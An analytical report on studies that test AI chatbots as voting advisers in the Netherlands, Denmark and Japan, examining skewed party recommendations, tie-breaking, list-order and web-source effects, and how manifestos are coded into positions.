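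The liberal parties D66 and VVD, the Socialist Party (SP) and the Party for the Animals (PvdD) came first much less often. The chatbots almost never put the Christian Democrats (CDA), the Farmer-Citizen Movement (BBB), the orthodox Protestant SGP or DENK first, even when the profile exactly matched one of these parties. The authority describes a "vacuum cleaner effect", in which the chatbots recommended GroenLinks-PvdA for most left-wing progressive profiles and the PVV for most right-wing conservative ones.

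Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025) sets the 56 per cent against the 15 parties in parliament. This comparison is meaningful because the authority chose the voter profiles. With equal numbers of profiles per party, a perfect adviser would put the PVV first for one profile in 15 and GroenLinks-PvdA first for another one in 15, about 13 per cent in total. The comparison would mean little if real voters had been asking, because the PVV had won the 2023 election and was leading the polls.

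Wrong answers must account for at least 43 of the 56 percentage points. Even if the chatbots got every PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA profile right, those profiles would account for only 13. The rest must be answers that named one of these two parties for a profile built from a different party.

| | Perfect adviser | Four chatbots together | Most lopsided chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First places for PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA | 13% | over 56% | over 80% |
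| First places left for the other 13 parties | 87% | under 44% | under 20% |
| First places that must be wrong | 0% | at least 43% | at least 67% |

The true error rates are probably higher, since the chatbots could also have confused the other 13 parties with each other. One bad chatbot does not explain the whole result. If all four answered equally often and the worst had a figure of about 80 per cent, the other three still averaged about 48 per cent.

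### Why the known answer matters

A lopsided total is better evidence of error in the Dutch test than it usually is, because the profiles are balanced, so we know what totals a perfect adviser would produce. Each profile also has its own right answer, so a checker can find individual errors as well as errors in the totals.

An exact profile's own party also comes first under a proximity rule whatever the weights are, an advantage the authority doesn't mention. The profile's distance from that party is zero on every statement, and multiplying zero by an importance rating still gives zero. Another party could tie only by giving the same answers on every statement that counts. In the German comparison, by contrast, the weights could change the answer.

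The task should also be easy, since the chatbot is given a party's own answers to statements that VAA makers picked because they divide the parties. A chatbot that can't recognise the CDA from the CDA's answers has failed at something easier than advising real voters, who often combine views that no party combines. Many voters are also torn between two or three parties.

Leiden University's *ChatGPT has left-wing bias in Stemwijzer voting advice application* (2023) describes an earlier Dutch experiment in which Merel van den Broek, a master's student, had ChatGPT fill in StemWijzer and found a clear left-liberal bias. The experiment tested the opinions ChatGPT expresses when asked for its own. It had no such answer key, because no party is the correct result for a chatbot. Its finding is also a poor guide to the advice a chatbot gives to others, since the party that the four chatbots named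 most often two years later was on the far right.

Researchers in Denmark used a design close to the Dutch one, with fictitious voters built from candidates' own answers. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that the chatbots recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. Candidates are a slightly less exact benchmark than parties, because a candidate can disagree with the party line and be closer to a rival party. But their answers resemble those of real voters more closely, since voters also don't agree with a party on everything.

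The Dutch pattern may not hold in other countries. In Denmark, the chatbots named the Moderates, a centrist party, too often, whereas in the Netherlands they hardly ever named centrist parties. In both tests, the chatbots overlooked some established parties, but which ones seems to depend on the country.

### Near misses and different statements

Counting first places, like counting matches in the German study, doesn't show how bad each error is. Suppose a profile copies Party A's answers to 30 statements, Party B agrees with A on 26 of them, and Party C agrees with A on 14. Naming B is a much smaller mistake than naming C.

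Incomplete profiles make the difference bigger. If a profile contains only ten of the 30 statements, drawn at random, there is an 18 per cent chance that it leaves out all four on which A and B disagree. Both parties then match the profile perfectly and belong in the defensible set, so naming B would not be an error. The chance of this happening with Party C is about three in 100,000.

Some of the Dutch errors are probably of the milder kind, since GroenLinks-PvdA may well be the second-best match for many profiles built from the SP or the Party for the Animals. Joost van der Burgt, the authority's project manager, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that AI can fail to distinguish parties with similar views on most issues. It is more worrying that profiles from the right and centre-right ended up with the PVV. Al Jazeera reports that the other major parties had all ruled out putting the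 PVV in power, so a VVD or CDA supporter who took this advice would be voting for a party that their own party refused to govern with.

The authority could measure this with data it already has, because it asked the chatbots for a top three. The chatbots matched the profile fairly well if the right party usually came second behind a close neighbour, but not if it was missing from the top three. A table showing how often the chatbots recommended each party for each profile, and how many answers that party shares with the profile's own party, would separate small mistakes from large ones.

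Near misses weaken the criticism that the chatbots gave people the wrong party, but they do much less to weaken the criticism that the chatbots were biased, because the errors mostly favoured the same two parties.

It is also unclear how often the two VAAs would agree. Kieskompas might match a profile built from StemWijzer to a different party. A researcher could test this on the themes both cover by entering each party's StemWijzer answers into Kieskompas and counting how often it ranked that party first. If it did so for 95 per cent of profiles, disagreement between the VAAs would explain few of the chatbots' errors. If it did so for 65 per cent, a chatbot that scored 60 per cent would be doing about as well as one VAA does at predicting the other. Even then, disagreement between the VAAs could explain the Dutch totals only if it also heavily favoured the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA, and there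 is no obvious reason why it would.

The choice of statements also matters. The SGP's religious outlook sets it apart, but its answers on housing or taxes may resemble those of other right-wing parties. If few statements cover religion or medical ethics, even a well-informed person might mistake an SGP profile for that of a bigger right-wing party. Political scientists could try to guess the party from the same profiles to show how much information the statements contain, and a chatbot shouldn't be expected to do better than they do.

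The 56 per cent also describes an imaginary electorate in which every party has equal support, so it does not estimate what Dutch voters were told. Among real users, more people would match the PVV than the SGP, so fewer of the PVV recommendations would be wrong. Those users are also disproportionately young. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports a survey in which 17.2 per cent of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, against 8.4 per cent of those aged 35 to 54 and 5.9 per cent of those aged 55 and over. Estimating the harm would require the error rate for each party's profiles, weighted by how many people with those profiles ask for advice.

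### Why two parties took most of the recommendations

TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog* reports that the authority does not think the chatbots were deliberately biased and attributes their shortcomings to the way they work. That seems right, if only because four competing companies are unlikely to share a wish to promote both Wilders and the Dutch left.

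According to Van der Burgt, a language model predicts likely text, so it picks a party on the right side of the spectrum that "seems like a safe choice". This could strongly favour the largest party. Suppose a chatbot can identify a voter as right-wing but can tell little else, and right-wing voters divide 40, 25, 20 and 15 per cent among four parties. Guessing the largest party would be correct 40 per cent of the time, more often than any other guess, so the chatbot would recommend that party to every right-wing voter. A chatbot that works this way predicts how such a person votes, although the person asked which party fits their views.

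This account fits the Dutch totals better than the idea that chatbots favour extreme parties. The authority calls the result a more polarised version of Dutch politics, but the SP is further left on economics than GroenLinks-PvdA, and the chatbots rarely put the SP first. The PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA were the two largest parties in the seat forecasts. Size can't fully explain the German results, though, because Gemini moved voters from the CDU/CSU to the smaller AfD.

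The chatbots recommended JA21 surprisingly often for a young right-wing party with comparatively little media coverage. A lack of training data also doesn't easily explain the CDA's result, because the party led Dutch governments for long periods from the 1970s onwards and there must be plenty of text about it.

The chatbots may also have ignored the difference between agreeing and agreeing strongly. On the Kieskompas scale, a CDA profile might "agree" with a limit on migration where the PVV "completely agrees". A chatbot that considers only which side the voter is on, and picks the party most associated with that side, would name the PVV. StemWijzer has no "completely agree" option, so this can't happen in the same way with its statements. A much larger PVV surplus for Kieskompas profiles than for StemWijzer ones would be good evidence for this explanation.

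### Refusing, or answering differently

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wants chatbots to stop giving voting advice. Van der Burgt compares requests for such advice with requests for help with improvised weapons, which chatbots already refuse. Companies had said before the test that they were taking measures to prevent voting advice, but the authority found that these often failed. It also argues that AI systems that give voting advice should meet the European Union's requirements for high-risk AI, which include accuracy and consistency.

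Its other criticism is that nobody outside the companies can trace why a chatbot chose a party, whereas anyone can look up why StemWijzer ranked one first. This transparency is a real advantage of VAAs, but it is separate from accuracy, because a VAA can still use a poor set of statements and a chatbot can name the right party without anyone being able to trace why. The test of known profiles is useful because it works without access to the model.

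Some researchers would use chatbots for tasks other than recommending a party. Jianlong Zhu of Saarland University told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that users should ask chatbots about parties rather than ask for a recommendation. In Zhu's research, participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using a chatbot and to feel better informed afterwards. Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University helped develop a chatbot that explains difficult terms in VAA statements, using answers written by researchers. Michel Schimpf's Wahl.Chat, launched for the 2025 German election, answers questions about parties from sources including their manifestos and indicates when it finds no answer.

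Giving a chatbot the party manifestos would help little if it already has accurate information about the CDA's positions but still defaults to the most popular party on that side. Running the test again with the parties' positions in the prompt, as with Gemini in Germany, would show how much of the problem comes from poor information.

### The municipal elections of 2026

Some AI-generated voting aids for the Dutch municipal elections in March 2026 failed at a more basic task, identifying which parties were standing. Many councils have parties that exist only in that town. In written answers to parliament, Heerma (2026), the interior minister, shared MPs' concern about voting aids in places such as Gouda, Leiden and De Ronde Venen that gave advice full of errors and even named non-existent parties. One of them, keus.nl, ran on Anthropic's Claude, and its maker took it offline.

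These recommendations are unwarranted under any standard or matching rule, because a party that isn't on the ballot can't be anyone's best match.

The authority tested chatbots again before these elections and warned on 12 March that they ignore local parties, according to the NL Times' *voting aid* page. Beeble, a company blog, reports that the test covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral, and that fewer than 1 per cent of recommendations named a specific local party. If that figure is accurate, the omission is striking, since local parties often win a significant share of the vote. But a lopsided total, which is the kind of evidence the 2025 design avoided, doesn't show that particular voters got the wrong party. To show that, a checker would need profiles built from the local parties' own positions in each town, and many small parties have never answered a VAA.

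Heerma said that the authority's 2025 findings had helped prompt talks with chatbot companies about their responsibilities. The government had always stayed out of voting aids to remain neutral, but the minister was also considering whether it should help keep them reliable. At the time, no Dutch body had the power to act against an AI voting aid that gave unreliable information.

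## Japan 2026: chatbots checked against the parties' own answers

The Dutch authority's profiles contained a party's answers to many statements, usually enough to tell one party from another. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) gave chatbots much less information before Japan's general election of 8 February 2026. Each invented voter stated only one view on one issue, and several parties usually shared that view. When the view was left-wing, the chatbots mostly named the Japanese Communist Party (JCP).

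Miyazaki and Hall treat this as a distortion, because other parties held the same positions as the JCP. Their objection is strong if a good adviser should spread its recommendations across all the tied parties, but weak if naming one of them is enough. Their supplement lists the parties' positions on each issue, so readers can work out which parties tied.

### One view per voter

Japanese voters choose a local candidate and, on a second ballot, a party. Miyazaki and Hall asked only about the party vote. In the last week of the campaign, they sent 36,300 requests to five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two versions of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. All five could search the web, and one version of Grok could also search the social network X. Real voters were asking similar questions. According to Asia News Network's *Voters using AI to choose candidates in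 Japan's upcoming general election*, the Yomiuri Shimbun, a national newspaper, counted 4,700 posts on X in January alone that asked Grok about the election.

Each request gave the voter's gender, region and type of area. In 24 of the 25 versions, it also named the policy that mattered most to the voter and added an opinion on it. These versions covered 12 issues, each with one left-wing and one right-wing opinion. On the constitution, for instance, the left-wing opinion was to protect Article 9, the clause that renounces war. The model had to name one party on the first line and could then briefly explain its choice.

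The prompt listed eleven parties. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) of Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi governed with the Japan Innovation Party. The JCP, the Social Democratic Party (SDP) and Reiwa Shinsengumi were on the left. The Centrist Reform Coalition, formed by a merger only weeks earlier, was a larger left-of-centre party. The other five were the Democratic Party for the People (DPP), the far-right Sanseito, the Conservative Party, Team Mirai and the Tax Cut Coalition.

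When the voter expressed no view, the models rarely named the JCP. GPT-5 Mini did so in 7 per cent of cases and the others in under 2 per cent. Three of the five models named the LDP in 41 to 50 per cent of cases, and the other two declined to choose more than half the time.

The JCP's share rose when voters held a left-wing opinion. Averaged over the 12 left-wing opinions, the party received about 29 per cent of GPT-4o Mini's answers, 50 per cent of Gemini's and around 60 per cent from each of the other three. These approximate shares add the increase Miyazaki and Hall report for each opinion to the JCP's share among voters with no view. Gender and region made little difference.

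On 17 March, Miyazaki and Hall repeated the exercise with four stronger models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. With web search on, left-wing opinions raised the JCP's share by 39 to 60 percentage points. This follow-up is much smaller, with 100 voter profiles per model in each condition. Only four of those profiles had no stated view, so each increase is measured against a baseline of four answers. The models could also read the election result by then. Still, the increases are too large to dismiss, and they are in the same range as those of the cheaper models.

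### Which parties shared the voter's view

For 10 of the 12 issues, Miyazaki and Hall took party positions from a questionnaire that the Yomiuri Shimbun sent to the parties for its VAA. This is self-placement, which StemWijzer and Wahl-O-Mat also use. For the other two issues, Miyazaki and Hall used Waseda University's summaries of the manifestos.

When the voter has stated only one view, a proximity rule picks the party whose answer is nearest to it. If several parties gave that answer, all of them belong in the defensible set. The issue's importance doesn't affect the result, because multiplying every party's distance by the same number leaves their order unchanged. The next table reconstructs the defensible set for the left-wing opinion on nine of the ten issues. The last column gives the approximate share of answers that named the JCP, for the model that named it least and the model that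 named it most.

| Voter's opinion | Parties with the nearest answer | JCP's share |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the constitution as it is | JCP, Reiwa, SDP | 39–99% |
| Spend on welfare rather than more defence | JCP, SDP | 59–87% |
| Keep the number of seats in parliament | JCP, Reiwa, SDP | 17–84% |
| Move away from nuclear power | JCP, Reiwa, SDP, Tax Cut Coalition | 33–92% |
| Let married couples keep separate surnames | Centrist Reform, DPP, JCP, Reiwa, SDP, Team Mirai | 10–55% |
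| Ban corporate donations | Centrist Reform, Innovation, JCP, Reiwa, Sanseito, SDP, Tax Cut Coalition | 34–100% |
| Fund social insurance by ability to pay | All ten parties that answered | 16–96% |
| Admit more foreign workers | Centrist Reform, JCP, SDP | 0–7% |
| Cooperate with China | Innovation, SDP | 1–68% |

On the first six issues, the JCP was always a correct answer but never the only one. Seven parties, from the JCP to the far-right Sanseito, wanted to ban corporate donations, yet both versions of Grok named the JCP at least 99 per cent of the time.

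The SDP has the best case for complaint. It gave the same answer as the JCP to nine of the ten Yomiuri questions. The exception was China, where the SDP favoured closer relations and the JCP answered "neither". On a scale from 1 to 5, that puts the SDP at 5 and the JCP at 3. For a voter who holds any combination of these left-wing views,

**Distance to the JCP − distance to the SDP = 2 × the importance of China**

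This can't be negative. The two parties tie if the voter doesn't mention China, and the SDP is closer if the voter does. So by the parties' own answers, the JCP couldn't be the only best match for any left-wing voter in the experiment, whatever weights the voter gave the issues. A model that filled in left-wing views on all the issues the voter hadn't mentioned should have named the SDP.

The social insurance question has a different problem, which is that it doesn't distinguish between the parties. The Yomiuri asked whether to raise the burden on the public to maintain benefits or to cut benefits to limit the burden, and every party that answered said "neither". Four of the five models still named the JCP between 77 and 96 per cent of the time. That choice may be warranted, because the voter asked for a fair system based on ability to pay, and the Yomiuri's question did not cover who should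 pay. *JCP Chief Says Tax Cut Must Be Paired with Funding Steps* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the JCP's leader, Tomoko Tamura, proposed raising taxes on large corporations to pay for a lower consumption tax. Her proposal isn't about insurance premiums, but it suggests that the JCP would favour a system based on ability to pay.

Miyazaki and Hall wrote their voters' opinions separately from the Yomiuri's questions, so a checker has to decide which answer each opinion is closest to. The defence opinion, for example, objects to *increasing* spending. Read literally, it also suits the seven parties that would hold spending at about 2 per cent of GDP. A voting advice application largely avoids this problem by putting the same statement to voters and parties.

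The tenth issue, the consumption tax, is missing from the table for the same reason. The left-wing voter wanted at least to abolish the tax on food. Four parties, including the LDP, told the Yomiuri that they wanted a "limited reduction", and six, including the JCP, wanted a permanent cut or abolition. A zero rate on food could count as either. According to Jiji Press, the JCP was campaigning for a rate of 5 per cent on everything, which is different from what this voter wanted. That difference seems to have affected the models' recommendations, since none named the JCP more than about 7 per cent of the time.

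### The answers that were wrong

China and foreign workers produced clearer errors, and these did not all favour the JCP.

GPT-5 Mini recommended the JCP to about 68 per cent of the voters who wanted cooperation with China, and Gemini recommended it to about 43 per cent. By the Yomiuri's data, the Innovation Party and the SDP were closer to these voters' position. But both versions of Grok recommended the LDP to more than 60 per cent of the same voters, and the LDP, like the JCP, had answered "neither".

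The JCP recommendations are easier to defend. In its 2026 manifesto, *高市自民・維新政権と正面から対決し、自民党政治そのものを変える*, the JCP blames Takaichi's remarks about a Taiwan emergency for the dire state of relations with China and promises to build a peaceful Asia through diplomacy, which is close to what the voter asked for. A party can want dialogue with Beijing and still not tick a box for "strengthening relations". If the parties were judged by their manifestos, the JCP would probably be in the defensible set, and the LDP would look worse than it does on the questionnaire.

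On foreign workers, GPT-5 Mini named the LDP to about 77 per cent of voters who wanted to admit more of them. The two versions of Grok did so for 76 and 72 per cent. The LDP had answered "neither", while the JCP, the SDP and Centrist Reform all leaned towards admitting more. The voter argued that companies were going bankrupt for lack of staff, which sounds more like a business lobby than a left-wing party. That argument may have influenced the models. The LDP's record may have too, since an LDP government introduced a new visa for workers in short-staffed industries in 2019.

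The LDP, the Innovation Party, the DPP, the Conservatives and the Tax Cut Coalition all told the Yomiuri that they supported amending the constitution. When voters held this right-wing position, the chatbots recommended the LDP between 70 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Recommendations for voters who opposed amendment were just as concentrated on the JCP.

Ties between parties don't explain all of the LDP's gains, because the models also named it to voters whose position it did not share. Only Team Mirai wanted to keep the consumption tax at its current level, but GPT-5 Mini named the LDP to about 68 per cent of voters who wanted that. Only the Innovation Party wanted defence spending above 2 per cent of GDP, but all five models named the LDP to more than two-thirds of voters who wanted that. The LDP would have a better claim to those voters if the Japanese prompt used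 the common phrase for "2 per cent or more". GPT-4o Mini named the LDP to about 13 per cent of voters who wanted to leave the constitution unchanged.

The pattern is broader than the paper's title suggests. On most issues, the models mainly recommended the LDP to voters on one side and the JCP to voters on the other, at the expense of the other nine parties. Judged by the parties' own answers, the clearest errors benefited the LDP at least as much as the JCP.

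### What to do with a tie

A model that simply matched voters to the closest party wouldn't necessarily spread its recommendations over the parties that tied, although Hall (2026) argues in *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* that it would. Many ordinary ways of breaking ties, such as choosing alphabetically or taking the first suitable party on a list, always pick the same party. An adviser that rated one party better by a tiny margin would also recommend that party to all of these voters. The recommendations would spread evenly only if the adviser picked at random, which few people would want.

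Miyazaki and Hall listed the parties in the same order in every prompt, with the LDP first, Centrist Reform second, the JCP fifth, Reiwa sixth and the SDP ninth. On the constitution, defence, parliamentary seats and nuclear power, the JCP was the first party on the list that shared the left-wing view. The LDP was the first that shared the right-wing view on the constitution. A model that chose the first good match on the list would produce much of the observed pattern, so the effect of list order deserves a check.

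The order of the list wouldn't explain all of the JCP's lead. Centrist Reform was listed before the JCP and also wanted to ban corporate donations, yet four of the five models gave the JCP about 90 per cent or more on that issue. The JCP did much less well on surnames, where Centrist Reform was also listed before it. Shuffling the list for each voter would be easy and would show how much the order matters.

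There may also be a sensible reason to prefer the JCP on some issues. The Japan Times (2024) describes it as a long-standing leader of left-wing calls for peace-based diplomacy and a prominent critic of the LDP over its slush-fund scandal. A voter whose main concern is corporate money in politics might reasonably prefer the party best known for attacking it to six others that hold the same position. This breaks the tie by how closely each party is associated with the issue, which the Yomiuri's answers don't record.

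When a model breaks a tie in favour of the JCP, individual voters have little to complain about, but the parties passed over do. Suppose 1,000 people who want to keep the constitution ask for a recommendation. An even split would send about 333 each to the JCP, Reiwa and the SDP. The web-only version of Grok would send about 990 to the JCP and no more than 10 to the other two combined. As described earlier, recommendations can tilt towards one party in this way without any of them being an error.

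The harm is greater because the models often recommended the same party in this experiment, so a voter who tried a second chatbot would often have got the same answer. If OpenAI's models had favoured Reiwa and xAI's had favoured the SDP, the effects would have partly cancelled out, and that voter would have heard of a second party.

Tactical voting might still justify passing over a small party on the party ballot, although Miyazaki and Hall argue that this ballot removes the problem. Japan fills the party-ballot seats in 11 regional blocks, and the smallest, Shikoku, has only six seats, so a vote for a minor party there is likely to elect nobody. But tactical voting can't explain why the models preferred the JCP to the SDP, since they barely changed their advice from one region to the next. The JCP was hardly a safe choice either, as it lost four of its eight seats in the election, according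 to Japan Press Weekly (2026), a newsletter close to the party.

The simplest remedy is to let the adviser name every party that ties. Miyazaki and Hall counted only the party on the first line, so a model that named the JCP there and then recommended Reiwa and the SDP as equally good would still have counted as recommending the JCP alone. The adviser could also ask the voter about a second issue. That would quickly separate the JCP from the Tax Cut Coalition, but only one of the ten Yomiuri questions, the one on China, would separate the JCP from the SDP.

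### Is the JCP's website the cause?

Miyazaki and Hall trace the JCP's advantage to the information the models can reach. The JCP publishes a daily newspaper, *Akahata* ("Red Flag"), on an open website, while Japan's major newspapers have put up technical barriers to AI companies' web crawlers. When Miyazaki and Hall asked the models to classify 30 web addresses as news media or public relations, the models sometimes classed party pages, including *Akahata*'s, as news. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026), the university's announcement of the study, goes further, stating flatly that the sources available to the models drive the results.

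The evidence for this comes mostly from citations. Party websites, chiefly the JCP's, were the main type of source in 42 per cent of GPT-5 Mini's answers. But the links may be a result of the recommendation rather than its cause, because an answer that recommends the JCP will naturally link to the JCP's website to support the recommendation. Comparing the links in answers that named the JCP with those in answers that named other parties would help to show which explanation is right.

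The comparison between models doesn't fit the explanation well either. Both versions of Grok relied mainly on national newspapers, especially the business daily Nikkei, yet they recommended the JCP to left-wing voters about as often as GPT-5 Mini did, and more often on the constitution and corporate donations. If reading the JCP's own pages were the main cause, the model that cited them most should have recommended the party more often than the others.

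Classing *Akahata* as news is at most a minor error, as Miyazaki and Hall accept, because it looks like a newspaper and carries signed editorials. It would matter more if a model relied on *Akahata*'s account of other parties, but they did not test for that.

The most direct test is to switch the search off, which Miyazaki and Hall did after the election. For GPT-4o Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the effect of left-wing opinions on the JCP's share stayed the same or grew slightly. For GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash it shrank substantially but remained positive. The stronger models hardly changed:

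| | Rise in JCP's share with search | Rise without search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 points | 60 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 46 points | 40 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 points | 42 points |

Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer 96 of its 100 requests without search, so it has no usable comparison.

Live access to the JCP's website therefore can't be the main reason in most of these models, though it may well be part of the reason in the two that weakened. What the models find online also affects how they break some ties. When Grok searched X as well as the web, the JCP's share fell from about 92 to 67 per cent among voters opposed to nuclear power and from 84 to 62 per cent among those who wanted to keep the number of seats. Across all voters, Reiwa gained the most, but only by 1.9 points.

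The open website could also matter through training. Companies have probably trained their models on decades of free articles from a daily newspaper, and switching off search doesn't remove any effect of that training. This explanation is plausible, and it would account for the agreement between different companies' models, which are trained on much of the same public text. But it is a guess that none of these runs can test. It would also need a different remedy, because a preference learned in training could easily survive even if newspapers let search tools back in, as Hall suggests they might through licensing deals.

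In the main panel, the training data for OpenAI's and Google's models ended by January 2025, a year before Centrist Reform existed, so without search they were unlikely to recommend it. That could inflate the JCP's share on surnames or donations, but not on the constitution or parliamentary seats, where Centrist Reform didn't share the voter's view.

The explanation offered for the Dutch results was that chatbots fall back on the largest party on the voter's side. That fits the LDP but not the JCP, since Centrist Reform was bigger and Reiwa had won nine seats in 2024 to the JCP's eight. If the models have a default left-wing party, it is the JCP, which has the longest history and the most obvious name. Researchers have used Japanese manifestos to test a different question, whether models know the positions of the less famous parties at all.

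The hidden-name test proposed for Gemini in Germany, using the Yomiuri answers as the party positions, would help separate these causes. Another run could block the JCP's website but leave the rest of the web open.

### Silence and "neither"

These checks depend on the parties' own answers, and parties can choose what to reveal, most obviously by not answering. Reiwa gave the Yomiuri no answer on defence spending, so the table omits it for that issue. It opposes amending the constitution and gave the same answer as the JCP on several other issues, so it might well have sided with the JCP and the SDP on defence spending. A checker who treats a missing answer as a mismatch would call a Reiwa recommendation unwarranted just because the party left a question blank.

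Parties often don't answer questions from campaigners. The Innovation Party, the Conservatives and Team Mirai gave no answers to a survey by a coalition that wants to abolish the consumption tax (消費税廃止各界連絡会, *2026年衆議院議員選挙 政策アンケート結果*, 2026). The Innovation Party, the Conservatives and Sanseito left most of a survey by the Japan Association for Refugees blank (難民支援協会, *2026年衆議院議員選挙*, 2026).

The study had no scaled answers on the treatment of foreigners who have settled in Japan, but the refugee survey offers some evidence. The JCP, the SDP, Reiwa and Centrist Reform all backed eight separate proposals on discrimination, asylum and detention, so the four parties are tied on all eight. The models nevertheless recommended the JCP to between 20 and 85 per cent of the voters who wanted long-term foreign residents treated better.

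Manifestos can also omit positions that parties hold. The JCP opposed a proposed anti-espionage law, but the Waseda summaries record firm opposition from the SDP and nothing from the JCP. Japan Press Weekly's *Lawyers oppose an 'anti-spy law' and a 'national intelligence agency'* (2026) reports that a JCP member of the upper house spoke at a rally against the law two weeks after the election, alongside the SDP's Mizuho Fukushima. The models named the JCP in 57 to 93 per cent of cases. Those answers were probably right, although a check against the summaries alone would mark them wrong and accept only the SDP for a voter worried about the law.

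A party can also answer "neither", which on a five-point scale can place it closer to a voter than a party that takes clear positions. A voter who mildly supports one proposal and mildly opposes another is at 4 and 2. A party that answered "neither" to both is at 3 and 3, a total distance of 2. A party that fully supported both is at 5 and 5, a distance of 4. The evasive party is therefore the closer match, even though it hasn't told the voter where it stands on either proposal.

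The pressure group Human Rights Now tried to prevent this. Its form, reproduced with the JCP's replies in ヒューマンライツ・ナウ's *「人権政策アンケート調査」へのご回答* (2026), asked parties to choose "for" or "against" wherever possible and to give their reasons if they chose "neither". A similar rule might have produced more useful answers on social insurance than the ten identical ones. The JCP supported separate surnames, and ヒューマンライツ・ナウ's *人権政策アンケート* (2026) shows that Centrist Reform did too, which confirms their tie in the Yomiuri's data.

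Some parties answer the questionnaires of voting advice applications (VAAs) strategically, as Dutch parties have, and the incentive to do so grows as more people use VAAs. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) identifies 11 ways to manipulate a VAA and measures their effects with data from Smartvote, the main Swiss VAA. A chatbot that relied on the same answers would have the same problem.

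### What parties say and how they vote

One way to test parties' answers is to compare them with later votes in parliament. Schwarz, Schädel and Ladner (2009), in *The Strength of Promissory Representation*, did this for 34 Smartvote questions that later came before the Swiss lower house. Fivaz and colleagues extended the Swiss work and added the Netherlands, where they matched 49 statements from the 2006 editions of StemWijzer and Kieskompas with votes on the same or very similar proposals.

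Swiss members of parliament voted in line with their answers 86 per cent of the time. The figure was over 93 per cent for the Greens and the Social Democrats and 76 per cent for the Christian Democrats, who sit nearer the centre. Smartvote reports a similarly good match for 2019 to 2023, with some deviations. In the Netherlands, opposition parties kept to their answers in 82 per cent of cases, but governing parties did so in only 51 per cent, which is close to chance.

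The Dutch governing parties sometimes voted against their own answers, but this doesn't show that they had lied. The Christian Democrats told voters that they favoured more nuclear power, then voted against both opposition motions asking for it and motions for a moratorium on new plants. Their coalition preferred to leave the matter to the government, so their votes reflect coalition discipline more than their views on nuclear power. Parties kept to their answers more often on issues they cared about. Fivaz and colleagues also had to leave out neutral answers, because a party that answered "neither" hadn't committed to a position that its votes could contradict.

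Parliamentary records would probably not help left-wing voters in Japan choose between the JCP and the SDP. Both were in opposition, where parties are freer to vote as they promised, and they often work together. In April 2026 they met to discuss the government's bill for a national intelligence council, according to Japan Press Weekly's *JCP exchanges views on key bills with SDP* (2026). The LDP, the Innovation Party and the DPP later voted for the bill, according to a reporter's question in *Prime Minister Takaichi spoke to the press regarding the act*, published by the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. All three had promised stronger intelligence services in their manifestos.

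Records matter more for governing parties. In the consumption tax survey, the LDP supported a cut, but in the budget debate after the election it opposed taking up the coalition's two demands. One demand was to abolish a tax invoice scheme that the LDP wanted to keep, so its refusal doesn't prove that its promise to cut the tax was empty. But a voter who cares about the tax would want to know about the refusal, and a matching rule that uses only the party's "for" answer would miss it.

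Hall thinks current models treat campaign marketing as data. A better adviser, in Hall's view, would accept the voter's stated values and then check whether a party's voting record matches its promises, whether evidence supports its proposals, and whether its donors want something else. These checks would also make it harder for parties to win recommendations by filling the web with agreeable text written for chatbots.

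That is good advice for a voter choosing between established parties. It is less useful to a voter considering Team Mirai or Centrist Reform, which had little or no record of their own, and the Dutch figures show that a governing party's votes can badly misrepresent its views. It also changes how a chatbot's recommendation should be checked. Recommending the LDP to a voter who wants more foreign workers conflicts with the party's answer to the Yomiuri, but may fit what LDP governments have done. If the chatbot's explanation cites that record, the checker has to assess the record before calling the recommendation a mistake.

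## Japan, South Korea and Germany: do models know where parties stand?

The tests in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan mostly scored the final recommendation, so they couldn't show whether a bad one came from poor knowledge of the parties or poor matching of voters to parties. Other researchers ask language models only about the parties. For Japan and South Korea, they check the models' answers against coded manifestos, and for Germany, against the parties' own answers to Wahl-O-Mat.

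### How coders turn a manifesto into numbers

The Manifesto Project's coders split each election programme into single statements, so a sentence that promises higher pensions and a lower fuel tax counts as two. They then assign each statement to one of 56 policy categories, such as "Welfare State Expansion" or "Environmental Protection". If 60 of a programme's 1,000 statements fall under "Welfare State Expansion", the party scores 6 per cent in that category.

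This work is slow. In *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding*, Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025) report a total of over three million sentences from 5,000 manifestos, and consider the dataset too expensive for anyone to replicate.

The percentages don't yet give a position. For that, the project has a left–right index called RILE, which takes 13 categories as right-wing and 13 as left-wing:

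**RILE = % of statements in right-wing categories − % in left-wing categories**

The RILE index runs from −100 to 100. A programme with 1,000 statements, 300 in left-wing categories and 150 in right-wing ones, has a RILE of 15 − 30 = −15. If the party adds 500 statements about technology, which is on neither list, the right-wing share falls to 10 per cent and the left-wing share to 20 per cent. RILE then moves a third of the way to the centre, to −10, even though the party has not changed any of its policies.

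Benoit and colleagues use a log-ratio scale that Lowe and three co-authors recommended in 2011, which compares the two sides only with each other:

**Position = log((R + 0.5) / (L + 0.5))**

R and L are the numbers of right-wing and left-wing statements, and the 0.5 keeps the formula defined when either is zero. The example party scores log(150.5/300.5) = −0.69 with or without its technology chapter. But the scale is unstable when a party writes little. A party with three left-wing statements and no right-wing ones scores log(0.5/3.5) = −1.95, much further left than the example party, which has 300 left-wing statements and 150 right-wing ones.

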